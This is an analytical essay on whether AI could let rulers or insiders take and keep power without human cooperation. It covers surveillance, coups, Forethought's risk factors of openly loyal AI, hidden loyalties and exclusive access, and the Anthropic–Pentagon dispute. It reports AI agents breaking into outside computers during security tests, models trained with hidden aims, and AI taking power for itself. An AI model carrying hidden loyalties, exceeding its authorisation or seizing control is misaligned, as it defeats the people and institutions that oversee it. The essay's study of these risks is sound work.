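Arendt's button destroys people, which is only one of the things a ruler needs done. The others may be harder to automate.

### Fighting

Unwilling soldiers have stopped some rulers but only delayed others. In November 1956, Soviet troops with no ties to the crowds in Budapest came in and crushed the Hungarian uprising. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, so the Chinese government arrested him and sent the army in without him. Rulers have long worked around reluctant soldiers by finding others who cared less about the victims, and with an army of obedient machines they would no longer need to.

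By late 2026, machines did some of the killing in war but little of a soldier's other work. In Ukraine, both sides have used huge numbers of remotely piloted drones, some of which can steer themselves to the target after jamming cuts off the pilot. Armies also use AI to choose targets. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from six countries, including Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The army says that analysts check each target against international law. According to investigative reports cited in the paper, analysts spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man, although roughly one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong. An analyst could still refuse to approve a target, but would have almost no time to find a reason to.

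The companies that supply the AI can also refuse to allow certain uses. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, told the online magazine Persuasion about a Pentagon contract for advanced AI that restricted its use for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. A supplier's refusal protects people only while the government cannot get similar AI elsewhere.

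To do without soldiers altogether, a ruler would need machines that could hold a town, search its houses and guard its prisoners, and other machines to repair and refuel them. In 2011 the US Air Force needed about 170 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock.

### Surveillance

A police state also relies on people to watch and report. When the Stasi tried to recruit East Germans as informers, many avoided recruitment by telling their friends about it, which made them useless as spies.

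Surveillance is probably where AI needs the least human help. Suppose each of East Germany's 16 million people had spoken and written 20,000 words a day, and the state had recorded all of it. Reading those 320 billion words each day would have taken about 2.7 million people working full time. Small AI models cost about ten cents per million words, so an AI could read everything for about $32,000 a day.

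AI surveillance would also make mistakes. If one person in 1,000 is organising resistance in a country of 16 million, an AI that finds all of them but wrongly flags one per cent of everyone else would list about 176,000 people. About 160,000 of them would have done nothing, and jailing them would give everyone else less reason to obey. Phones already contain most of the microphones and cameras that full automation would need, but the ruler would still need an investigator good enough to identify the organisers on the list.

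### Policing

In September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German official in occupied Copenhagen, learned when the round-up of Denmark's Jews would begin and warned Danish politicians. A machine that simply followed its orders would not have given that warning. More than 7,000 people escaped to Sweden, many in fishing boats. Bernstein notes that Arendt considered Denmark one of the few successes of nonviolent resistance in the war.

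In the policing systems that Sania and colleagues studied, AI helps officers find people, and the officers still make the arrests. The Moscow metro introduced face recognition for paying fares, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some past protesters reported that police detained them before big holidays, when no protest had begun. In Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs in large numbers, a police platform collects medical, location, electricity and many other kinds of data. Its cameras use advanced AI, but simple rules determine whom to detain. Repression on that scale required a large police force but not very capable AI.

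Replacing police officers would require robots that could enter a flat, identify a particular tenant and take her to a cell unharmed. No police force had such robots by late 2026. A ruler might manage without such robots if he could punish people remotely. In February 2022 Canadian banks, acting under emergency powers, froze more than 200 accounts linked to a protest that had blocked central Ottawa. The freeze depended on the cooperation of bank staff, but a state that ran the payment system itself could freeze a million accounts almost as easily as one.

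### Administration

Officials can stop a ruler by refusing to carry out orders. In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and he gave up after four days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler limit on rulers. Officials use judgement when they apply a law, so a harsh rule can become milder in practice.

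AI could do much of a clerk's work by late 2026, but far cruder software had already replaced clerks in some government work. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income figures to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of having received too much in benefits, and left them to prove otherwise. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that the automation kept ministers from hearing about the damage, and that a human bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. Nobody can check that comparison, but automation can clearly remove officials who would object and keep news of failures from reaching those in charge. If a ruler relied on an automated system to draft his papers and choose what information reached him, the system might end up making most of the decisions.

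City officials in Amsterdam shut down SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud, after tests showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag foreigners. To replace those officials, a government would need a system that could find such faults in itself and report them to someone who wants to know about them.

### Production

Millions of workers went on strike against Kapp in the same four days, leaving Berlin without water, power or trains. Machines are further from overcoming strikes than any other kind of refusal. The world has about five million industrial robots and some 3.5 billion workers. If each robot replaced one worker, the number of robots would have to double nine or ten times to replace them all. That would take nearly 60 years at the recent rate of one doubling every six years, or about a decade if the number doubled every year, which Forethought considers possible.

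Partial automation could weaken strikes well before then. A ruler who can keep the power stations, ports and food deliveries running with machines can wait until the strikers run out of money.

### When refusing together no longer helps

In the model of obedience, a person is better off refusing than obeying only if enough others also refuse, and the number required rises in proportion to the number of people the ruler can punish. The table again assumes ten million people and a punishment 20 times as bad as obeying.

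| People the ruler can punish | How many must refuse before it pays | Each person's risk if all ten million refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | More than 200,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | More than 2 million | 1% |
| 500,000 | More than 10 million | 5% |
| 10 million | No number is enough | 100% |

Mass refusal therefore stops protecting anyone once the ruler can punish one person in 20. If the punishment is ten times as severe, he only needs to be able to punish one in 200.

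Surveillance could deter mass refusal with far fewer prison cells than it would take to hold everyone who refused. A threat to punish the first 10,000 people who refuse works only if people know roughly where they would come in the order, and a system that recorded each refusal to the second could show them.

Machines also make a sudden collapse less likely, because they keep working if the guards leave. Suppose a ruler can punish a million people, with guards providing 60 per cent of that capacity and machines 40 per cent. If every guard leaves, the ruler can still punish 400,000 people, so more than eight million would have to refuse before refusing was worth the risk.

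An automated army still needs technicians, who can leave just as guards can, but there are fewer of them to keep happy. With $10 billion a year to spend on loyalty, a ruler could pay 200,000 guards $50,000 each or 5,000 technicians $2 million each. Each technician can do him more harm, though. He may hardly notice if 500 guards desert, but 500 technicians are a tenth of the people who keep his army working.

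The model leaves out the output the ruler loses when he punishes workers. If he jails a tenth of the workforce, he loses roughly a tenth of what it produces, so he has good reason not to carry out a threat against everyone. If machines do the work, he loses very little. This makes his threats easier to believe, but it doesn't make his promise to spare those who obey any more believable.

### Governments that need their people

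Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs willing recruits may have to give them political rights. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters even more than elections, and that people overlook it because no state has ever been without it.

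On this account, citizens can lose control of their government without anyone planning a coup. Governments adopt AI because it costs less than officials, does not take bribes or build its own following, and helps the country keep pace with its rivals. Public services may well improve. But as AI brings in more of the revenue and does more of the policing, governments lose less by ignoring voters or taking back their rights, even if parliaments still meet. Welfare payments could keep people fed but weaken their control further, because they would rely for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

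*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another way a similar outcome could arise. It argues that a single AI with a duty to look after people might find it rational to let them keep their formal authority but make it ineffective. The paper compares this to Alexis de Tocqueville's description of a mild, all-providing government that would keep its citizens "in perpetual childhood".

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent. These states are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say in government.

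The evidence on oil states is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that more oil income did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, state ownership of the source of income matters a great deal. Earlier institutions probably matter too, since Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

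Oil states do not always neglect people they do not need, and being needed gives people little protection if they are easy to replace. Kuwait and Qatar spend heavily on their citizens, who have limited political rights. Migrants do most of the work but have even fewer rights, because the state can send them home and hire others.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, dispute the comparison with oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the idea of the rentier state, applied the term to states that get most of their income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. If private citizens owned the AI, Goldstein and Salib argue, the government would have to tax them, and they could withhold the money or stop production, much as workers can strike. If a single company owned nearly all the AI, voters could elect a government that would seize the company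 or regulate it heavily. Goldstein and Salib also think human work might keep its value even if AI were better at everything, because AI would be busy with the most valuable tasks.

The comparison with a strike is the weakest part of the argument. Workers who strike take their skills with them, but a government that seizes a data centre may be able to keep it running. In Schelling's terms, it could take by brute force what it would otherwise have to bargain for. The owners' refusal to cooperate would limit the government only if courts and police protected them, or if nobody else could operate the machines. So the argument is strongest in countries where the law still binds whoever commands the police, including any automated police.

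*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, concludes from the rentier comparison that governments should pass such taxes early, while they still have a reason to look after people. A tax would provide money, but it would not by itself make the state need its citizens. Goldstein and Salib answer that generous redistribution would let ordinary people buy a share of the AI, so the state would then depend on many owners for its revenue.

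### Machines that may not obey

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines would have to trust the machines to obey him. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without authorisation during security tests. Hundreds of agents took part in one of these attacks. If the companies that made the agents could not keep them within their instructions, a ruler might not be able to either.

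Copies of the same AI may also fail together. Suppose each of 100,000 human soldiers has an independent one per cent chance of refusing an order. About 1,000 would refuse, and the rest would carry it out. If 100,000 robots all run one AI that has a one per cent chance of refusing, usually none of them would refuse, but one time in 100 they all would. A hacker, or a programmer who had hidden a flaw, could also make them all refuse at once. The ruler could use several different AIs, but then he would have more systems to keep under control.

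Goldstein and Salib add that AI agents might have goals of their own and bargain with leaders, as groups of people do now. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, makes the stronger claim that authoritarian states will lose control of autonomous AI just as democracies will, though he argues mainly from legal theory. Disobedient AI would not necessarily help the population, however, because its reasons for disobeying might have nothing to do with anyone's welfare, unlike those of a soldier who refuses to fire because his neighbours are in the crowd.

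Rulers also need knowledge that force is bad at extracting. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Goldstein and Salib argue that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is in people's heads, in a form they could not easily put into words. They reveal it only when they choose between real goods at real prices. An AI planner could process far more data than Soviet planners did, but it would still lack whatever people reveal only through free choices. Terror makes people even less forthcoming and less willing to act. Arendt thought that Stalin's officials ended his terror because they realised it would paralyse the country, though she did not think it would have led to an uprising. These limits of force matter less to a ruler whose machines already produce everything he wants.

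The people at the top must also agree among themselves. Arendt thought masters controlled their slaves, who always outnumbered them, more through organisation and solidarity than through better weapons. Robot soldiers could make the ruling group much smaller. But unless one person could operate and repair everything alone, the group would still need accepted rules about who gives orders and who takes over when the leader dies, and any member might try to seize the machines.

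### A dispute over superintelligence and democracy

A 2026 forum post, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, applies Arendt's exception to the extreme case of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. The post argues that rights and the rule of law survive because no single bad actor can do too much damage, and that ASI would end this balance even if it did exactly what its owners asked. Neither an army nor a legislature could force the owners to give it up, so democracy would continue only if the owners allowed it.

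The post describes two possible safeguards. AI might advance slowly, with control spread so widely that no new generation could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the ASI might be designed to refuse orders that violate people's liberties, as soldiers have sometimes done out of conscience. But an AI that nobody can order to abandon democracy is also hard to correct, so a mistake in its design might be permanent.

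One reader of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* replied that overwhelming military superiority had not given the United States stable government in Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan, because running a society takes human cooperation. The reader also asked what kind of AI the post meant. A data centre full of brilliant AIs, with some military drones, would still rely on the surrounding country for energy and staff. An AI with more physical capacity than the United States would not, but the reader thought it was at least five to 15 years away, giving democracies time to adapt. On LessWrong, where the post also appeared, a reader noted that Robert Oppenheimer had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and that the bomb had not led him to take over. Another thought that AI able to do most human work would probably destroy democracy even without superintelligence.

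The wars and the bomb are weak evidence here, since every weapon involved needed people to operate it. The distinction between the two kinds of AI is more useful because it shows that the outcome depends on robots and power stations as well as on intelligence. On present evidence, a ruler could automate surveillance years before he could automate arrests, and arrests probably well before the whole economy. During those years he would know much more about his subjects but would still need many of them to make arrests and keep the economy running.

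### What the leader wants from people

How much authority a leader needs depends on what it is trying to get.

| Aim | What it needs from people | Whether force could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rivals from building a technology | That they do not build it | Perhaps, if the leader can find and destroy every attempt |
| Take land or minerals | Nothing, if machines do the work | Yes |
| Tax an existing economy | Steady work and honest records | Partly, since people will work less and hide more |
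| Gain from trade and new ideas | Willing effort | Seldom |
| Win recognition as the rightful ruler | Sincere belief | No |

A leader that wants only to stop rival AI programmes might never need authority, as long as those programmes require huge data centres that satellites can see. If later methods needed only a few machines in a basement, the leader would have to search everywhere and would want local people to report what they saw. A leader that wants the population to do well also has a reason to limit its control over them. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* argues that free people are reasonably good at improving their own lives, and that no ruler could easily do that for them by command.

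If an AI took power for itself and had no use for people, it would not need their work or their approval. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. In the paper's model, even if the AI cares nothing for the group that controls it, that group does well until the AI can manage almost entirely without humans. Everyone else comes to depend on the AI's concern for them much sooner. Laws could protect them only if enforced, and once people had lost their leverage, enforcement would have to come from another AI or a constraint inside the first one.

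## Who would command the capability inside the leading country or company

A leading country or company is made up of many people, who may have different aims. The United States has a president, a Congress, courts and some three million people who work for the armed forces. An AI laboratory has a chief executive, a board, investors and the engineers who know how its systems work. A lead big enough to overpower other countries might also let a few of the people inside the leading country or company overpower the rest.

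Control over a powerful system has three parts, which can belong to different people:

- Possession means having the system itself. For AI, that means the weights and the computers that run them.
- Practical direction means being able to get the system to do what one wants.
- Legal right means being entitled to decide what the system does.

In 1948, Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the atomic bombs and left them with a civilian agency. The Air Force flew the only planes that could drop them, and only the president had the right to order their use. An atomic attack therefore needed the cooperation of all three.

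In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal right to choose who ran the company, but it could not make its decision last without the staff's cooperation. If AI had already been doing the employees' work, the outcome would have depended on whose instructions the AI followed.

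### Why officers join a coup

Soldiers in a coup, like the OpenAI employees, each have to guess what their colleagues will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Danny Orbach's 2017 review of the book, explains that Singh rejected the common views that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election among officers. Both sides want to rule the country intact, so they avoid heavy fighting, and the losers usually give up or flee. In Ghana, most of the officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They joined the side they expected to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

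A simple calculation shows why politics might matter so little. Suppose an officer loses s if he ends up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and that serving the rebels would cost him a further d because he dislikes them. If he thinks the rebels' chance of winning is p, joining them costs him (1 − p)s + d on average, while staying loyal costs him ps. He joins if:

p > ½ + d/(2s)

Suppose an officer dislikes the rebels but considers prison ten times as bad as serving them. He joins once he thinks they have more than a 55 per cent chance of winning. An officer who slightly prefers the rebels joins at just under 50 per cent, so the same news could persuade both officers.

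This is why plotters try to seize the broadcasting stations. On Singh's account, they should announce that they have already won and not waste time explaining why they deserve to. He calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Senior generals succeed more often than junior officers because they have the contacts to persuade others that the matter is settled. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters commanded far more force than their opponent, Boris Yeltsin, but his side spread stories that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey, and called off their attack on the parliament.

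The same reasoning can protect a government that nobody likes. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* models an army of officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived some coup attempts, everyone knows it is fairly strong. Each officer may then stay loyal, however unhappy he is, because he expects nobody else to rebel.

### When holding the capital was not enough

In February 1936 a group of junior Japanese officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several political and military leaders, and occupied a large part of the city centre. The senior generals were divided, and at first those who sympathised with the rebels were better placed. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put down the rising, and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals did not act. According to Orbach, the emperor's intervention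 decided the outcome, and the army took three days to end the rising only because its generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

The emperor's order probably affected both sides of the formula. An officer who thought the emperor divine could no longer bear to serve the rebels. If d is as large as s, even certain victory would not win him over. He also knew that his colleagues felt the same way, which lowered his estimate of p.

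Other plotters have also failed because too few people recognized their authority. Kapp's soldiers held Berlin in 1920, but the civil service ignored him. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army supported them, but few believed it after the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels took a major television station and announced that they were in charge. President Erdoğan responded using an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, and all the main opposition parties denounced the coup.

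Orbach concludes that Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Singh's data begin in 1950, and seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. The criticism is fair, but it amends Singh's theory more than it refutes it. A divine emperor or an elected president matters partly because each officer expects the others to listen to him.

### Three checks that AI could remove

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen to these restraints if AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replaced soldiers. AI was far from this level when they wrote. They identify three risk factors, each of which would weaken a different check on people in power.

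AI that is openly loyal to a particular leader would remove the chance that soldiers and officials refuse an order. An army could adopt such AI without anyone planning a coup, because a head of state who legally commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to ask that military robots follow his orders. If war threatens and the designers are in a hurry, they may never settle what the robots should do when his orders conflict with the law.

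The second is hidden loyalty. A system might appear to serve an army or a ministry while serving somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that made it. At present, secretly giving a prominent model such a loyalty would be hard because many people work on it. If AI did the development, those people would no longer be there to notice, and a disloyal system might help build its successors. This would weaken the checks provided by colleagues and the buyer's own tests.

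A 2025 experiment gives some evidence of how well tests work. Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. This is encouraging about audits with full access, but the model was much less capable than the ones Forethought worries about.

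Exclusive access is the third risk factor. If everyone had equally good AI, a small group would find it hard to take over a country, because others could use their own systems to resist. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs and faster research may leave fewer developers at the frontier. Inside each developer, executives may keep the best systems from the staff for security reasons, or replace the staff with AI. A few people could then have much better AI than anyone else, and outsiders might not know it existed.

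Each risk can make the others worse. A chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can more easily hide a loyalty to himself in the systems that workforce builds, and exclusive access makes the hidden loyalty harder for anyone else to find.

| Risk factor | Check it would weaken | Main safeguards that Forethought proposes |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Soldiers and officials can refuse | AI that puts the law above any leader's orders; no one person commands enough robots for a coup |
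| Hidden loyalty | Colleagues and buyers can notice | Independent audits with access to training data and code; separate teams for each stage of development; several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | Other groups have similar abilities | Companies disclose what their internal systems can do; staff, auditors and legislators can use them too |

Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any domestic uprising, so they could still refuse orders in the situation where refusal matters most.

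These safeguards have drawbacks. Many steps towards a seizure of power, such as lobbying, are legal, and looking for a flaw in a computer system to repair it is much like looking for one to exploit, so a model that refused everything suspicious would be less useful. Wider access reduces the danger from insiders but increases the danger from terrorists and foreign spies. Forethought therefore recommends different rules for different abilities. Most people could have AI that gives strategic advice, the people who defend important networks should get hacking tools first, and weapons design should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it.

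The people best placed to seize power could also most easily remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that they could not remove every safeguard alone, and that many coups may be opportunistic. A chief executive who would never spend years planning a coup might still be tempted if he found he could take power in an afternoon. This is a good reason to expect modest safeguards to help, though they would offer little protection against someone determined and patient.

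Control could also become concentrated without a coup. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described a version of the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which elections continue but AI companies shape the choice of candidates and a small group decides foreign policy and investment. She doubts that constitutional checks, which developed over centuries at the speed of human work, would carry over to organisations that act much faster. Her scenario does not depend on robots with hidden loyalties, so auditing for them would not prevent it.

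### What would still hold with automated forces

Singh's theory that coups are not battles depends on people guessing at one another's intentions. Robots that obey one commander would not have to guess, so if they made up the whole army, a coup would be much more like a battle.

Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening. Often the other units stood aside because they thought the outcome was settled. In an army that was only partly automated, a few battalions of robots could succeed this way only if the commanders of the remaining forces, human and automated, also thought the outcome was settled. The expectations of the people who run the power stations and the banks would matter too.

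Those expectations might be easier to manipulate if every officer took advice from the same AI system, because whoever controlled it could influence all of them at once. Yeltsin's supporters, by contrast, had to mount a large campaign to persuade Moscow that the plotters were finished. If the officers used systems from several suppliers, the advice might conflict, which would give them a reason to check it.

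Recognition would also still matter, but people would have to decide much earlier whose orders to recognize. "Follow the law" is a clear instruction as long as everyone agrees what the law is. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each declare that the other is acting illegally, and an automated army would need a way to choose between them. Japan's officers in 1936 could wait to hear from the emperor, but the designers of a robot army would have to make that choice years in advance, and they might make it without realizing it.

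### Formal authority in late 2026

In the United States, the legal right to direct a frontier AI system begins with the company that owns it. A company's board can normally dismiss the chief executive, but boards differ in how independent they are. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace its directors. Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to choose most of the company's board. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors.

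All three companies have published safety policies that set out tests and precautions for more dangerous systems, but each company can rewrite its own policy. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Some US states have passed laws that impose duties on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. It also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must explain how they use outside assessors, but they need not commission an audit. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or very large losses from weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes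 control, so a chief executive who made his company's AI loyal to himself might break none of its main rules until it was too late to stop him. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents.

Federal oversight is mostly voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

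1. Internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which would receive reports from the internal team and the auditor and see that the company fixed any problems.

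iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding. It is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They would "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

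The accord could help with some of the dangers Forethought describes, because an auditor who reports to an independent committee does not have to go through the chief executive. But the company still chooses the auditor, and the audit's value will depend on how much the auditor can see, as it did for the four teams in 2025. The threats listed in the accord would also come mainly from outsiders or the models themselves. The accord gives Congress and the courts no new way to find out who inside a company can direct its best systems.

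### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the American military shows that possession of a capability, practical direction of it and legal right over it can lie with different parties. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department later sought access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two possible uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, and negotiations broke down.

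According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The judge called the record offered to justify these actions "slim".

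That court ruled for Anthropic in August. It found that the designation was invalid under one statute and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, while the second covers "any person". The majority therefore held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning harm. The dissenting judge thought that the second statute, like the first, required malicious intent.

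By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model, which could still limit what the department could do with it. The department could therefore have a working copy without fully controlling it in practice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence, including Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also told the department that a possible operation would violate its terms of use.

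Both sides have a serious argument about who should command. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Voters can remove the government that runs the armed forces, but not a company that decides which missions its AI will support. But 17 former national security officials told the court that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour. They also warned that no developer could keep its safety promises if every safeguard the Pentagon disliked led to a designation.

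The ruling lets the department exclude a supplier but not make Anthropic retrain Claude. Forethought had hoped that contract terms would restrain governments because a government cannot change them alone. The dispute suggests that a government may not need to change them if it can threaten a company's other business and buy from a competitor with less restrictive terms.

The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

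### One national project or several companies

Some people want the United States to combine its frontier AI work in a single project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. Forethought accepts that this could reduce other dangers. Developers that no longer had to race one another could spend more time on safety, and one well-guarded project might be harder to steal from than several companies. Pooling the country's chips could also lengthen its lead over foreign rivals.

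The same concentration would weaken domestic checks. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would know enough to audit its systems for hidden loyalties, and the project could not reliably audit itself using AI that might be disloyal. It would have no competitors pressing it to share its best systems. The armed forces would also depend on a single supplier, so one hidden loyalty or flaw could affect everything they used.

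Using several suppliers reduces that last danger only under certain conditions. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of a robot army, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone tampers with any one supplier's systems.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least a third of the army is compromised | Chance that most of it is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% | 5% |
| Three independent suppliers | 14% | 0.7% |
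| Three suppliers that all rely on one developer's AI, where the tampering occurs | 5% | 5% |

With three independent suppliers, tampering somewhere is almost three times as likely as with one, but it is far less likely to affect most of the army. Whether this is safer depends on what the rest of the army does. A compromised third will probably fail if the rest resists, but it may be enough if the other commanders stand aside, as officers often have. The suppliers are also not truly independent if all three use the same developer's AI to design their robots.

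A national project would tend to put possession of the capability, practical control of it and legal authority over it under one chain of command, possibly headed by a president who already commands the armed forces. Private companies keep possession and practical control partly outside the government. But their chief executives are unelected, and a company that pulled far ahead of the others would pose many of the same dangers as a national project, with fewer officials watching it.

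In early 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were too close in capability for general tests to separate them, so each had competitors that could recognise and examine much of what it did. While that remains true, the case for several companies is the stronger one with respect to coups. That case would weaken if one company took a clear lead, or if foreign spies were stealing models faster than the companies could secure them.

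If the government does centralise development, Forethought prefers a partnership with private firms to nationalisation, with several organisations allowed to sell access to the systems the project trained. Congress and the courts would oversee the project, and no single official could make the main decisions alone. Hadshar told Qureshi that she was sceptical of the Manhattan Project as a model. She was more enthusiastic about one based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, in which a governing body would hire several competing developers.

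## How control could be divided between the leader and everyone else

A leader that could defeat everyone else would still have to decide how much of the world to run itself, and the others would have to choose whether to wait for that decision.

### Four ways a lead could end

The leader could gain decisive physical capability, authority over society, both or neither. Each outcome would look different to the mayor of a city outside the leader's own country.

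If the leader has both decisive physical capability and authority over society, a mayor treats its rules much as she treats those of her own parliament. When a regulation on AI arrives, her staff apply it. A firm that dislikes it goes to court, and everyone accepts the ruling. She rarely sees the leader's drones because the leader seldom has to threaten anyone.

If the leader has decisive physical capability but no authority, a city official obeys it because it would punish her for refusing. Her clerks do as little as they can and send in unreliable figures. The leader has to watch her closely, replace her, or do without much of what the city could produce.

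A leader in this position might demand only that nobody in a city build weapons or AI that could threaten the leader. The city's mayor would still hold elections, set taxes and argue with the national government about local projects. Machines or inspectors would watch the factories and data centres, and the leader would close any laboratory that began forbidden work. Most residents might rarely think about the leader. The leader would need little authority because it would give few orders, but how little depends on what counts as a weapon. A factory that can make almost anything can make missiles, and an AI that designs medicines may be able to design a pathogen. A leader that worried about both could end up supervising most of the city's industry, even if it had never planned to govern the city.

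A world council with no army might have authority without capability. The mayor would follow its rules because she thought it had the right to make them, much as Iraqis followed Sistani. The council could settle many disputes with few resources, but if a nuclear-armed government ignored it, it could only ask other governments to act.

In the last outcome, the technological leader has neither decisive physical capability nor authority over society, as is the case in 2026. The mayor answers to her national government, which signs treaties with other countries and keeps an army in case they break them. The leader gets money and influence from its position but cannot give the mayor orders.

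### Why a rival might attack before the leader is ready

Suppose that a leader and a rival are dividing a prize worth 1, which stands for everything they both want to control. If they went to war today, each would have a 0.5 chance of winning the whole prize and would lose 0.1 from the fighting. Each can therefore expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the rival between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting.

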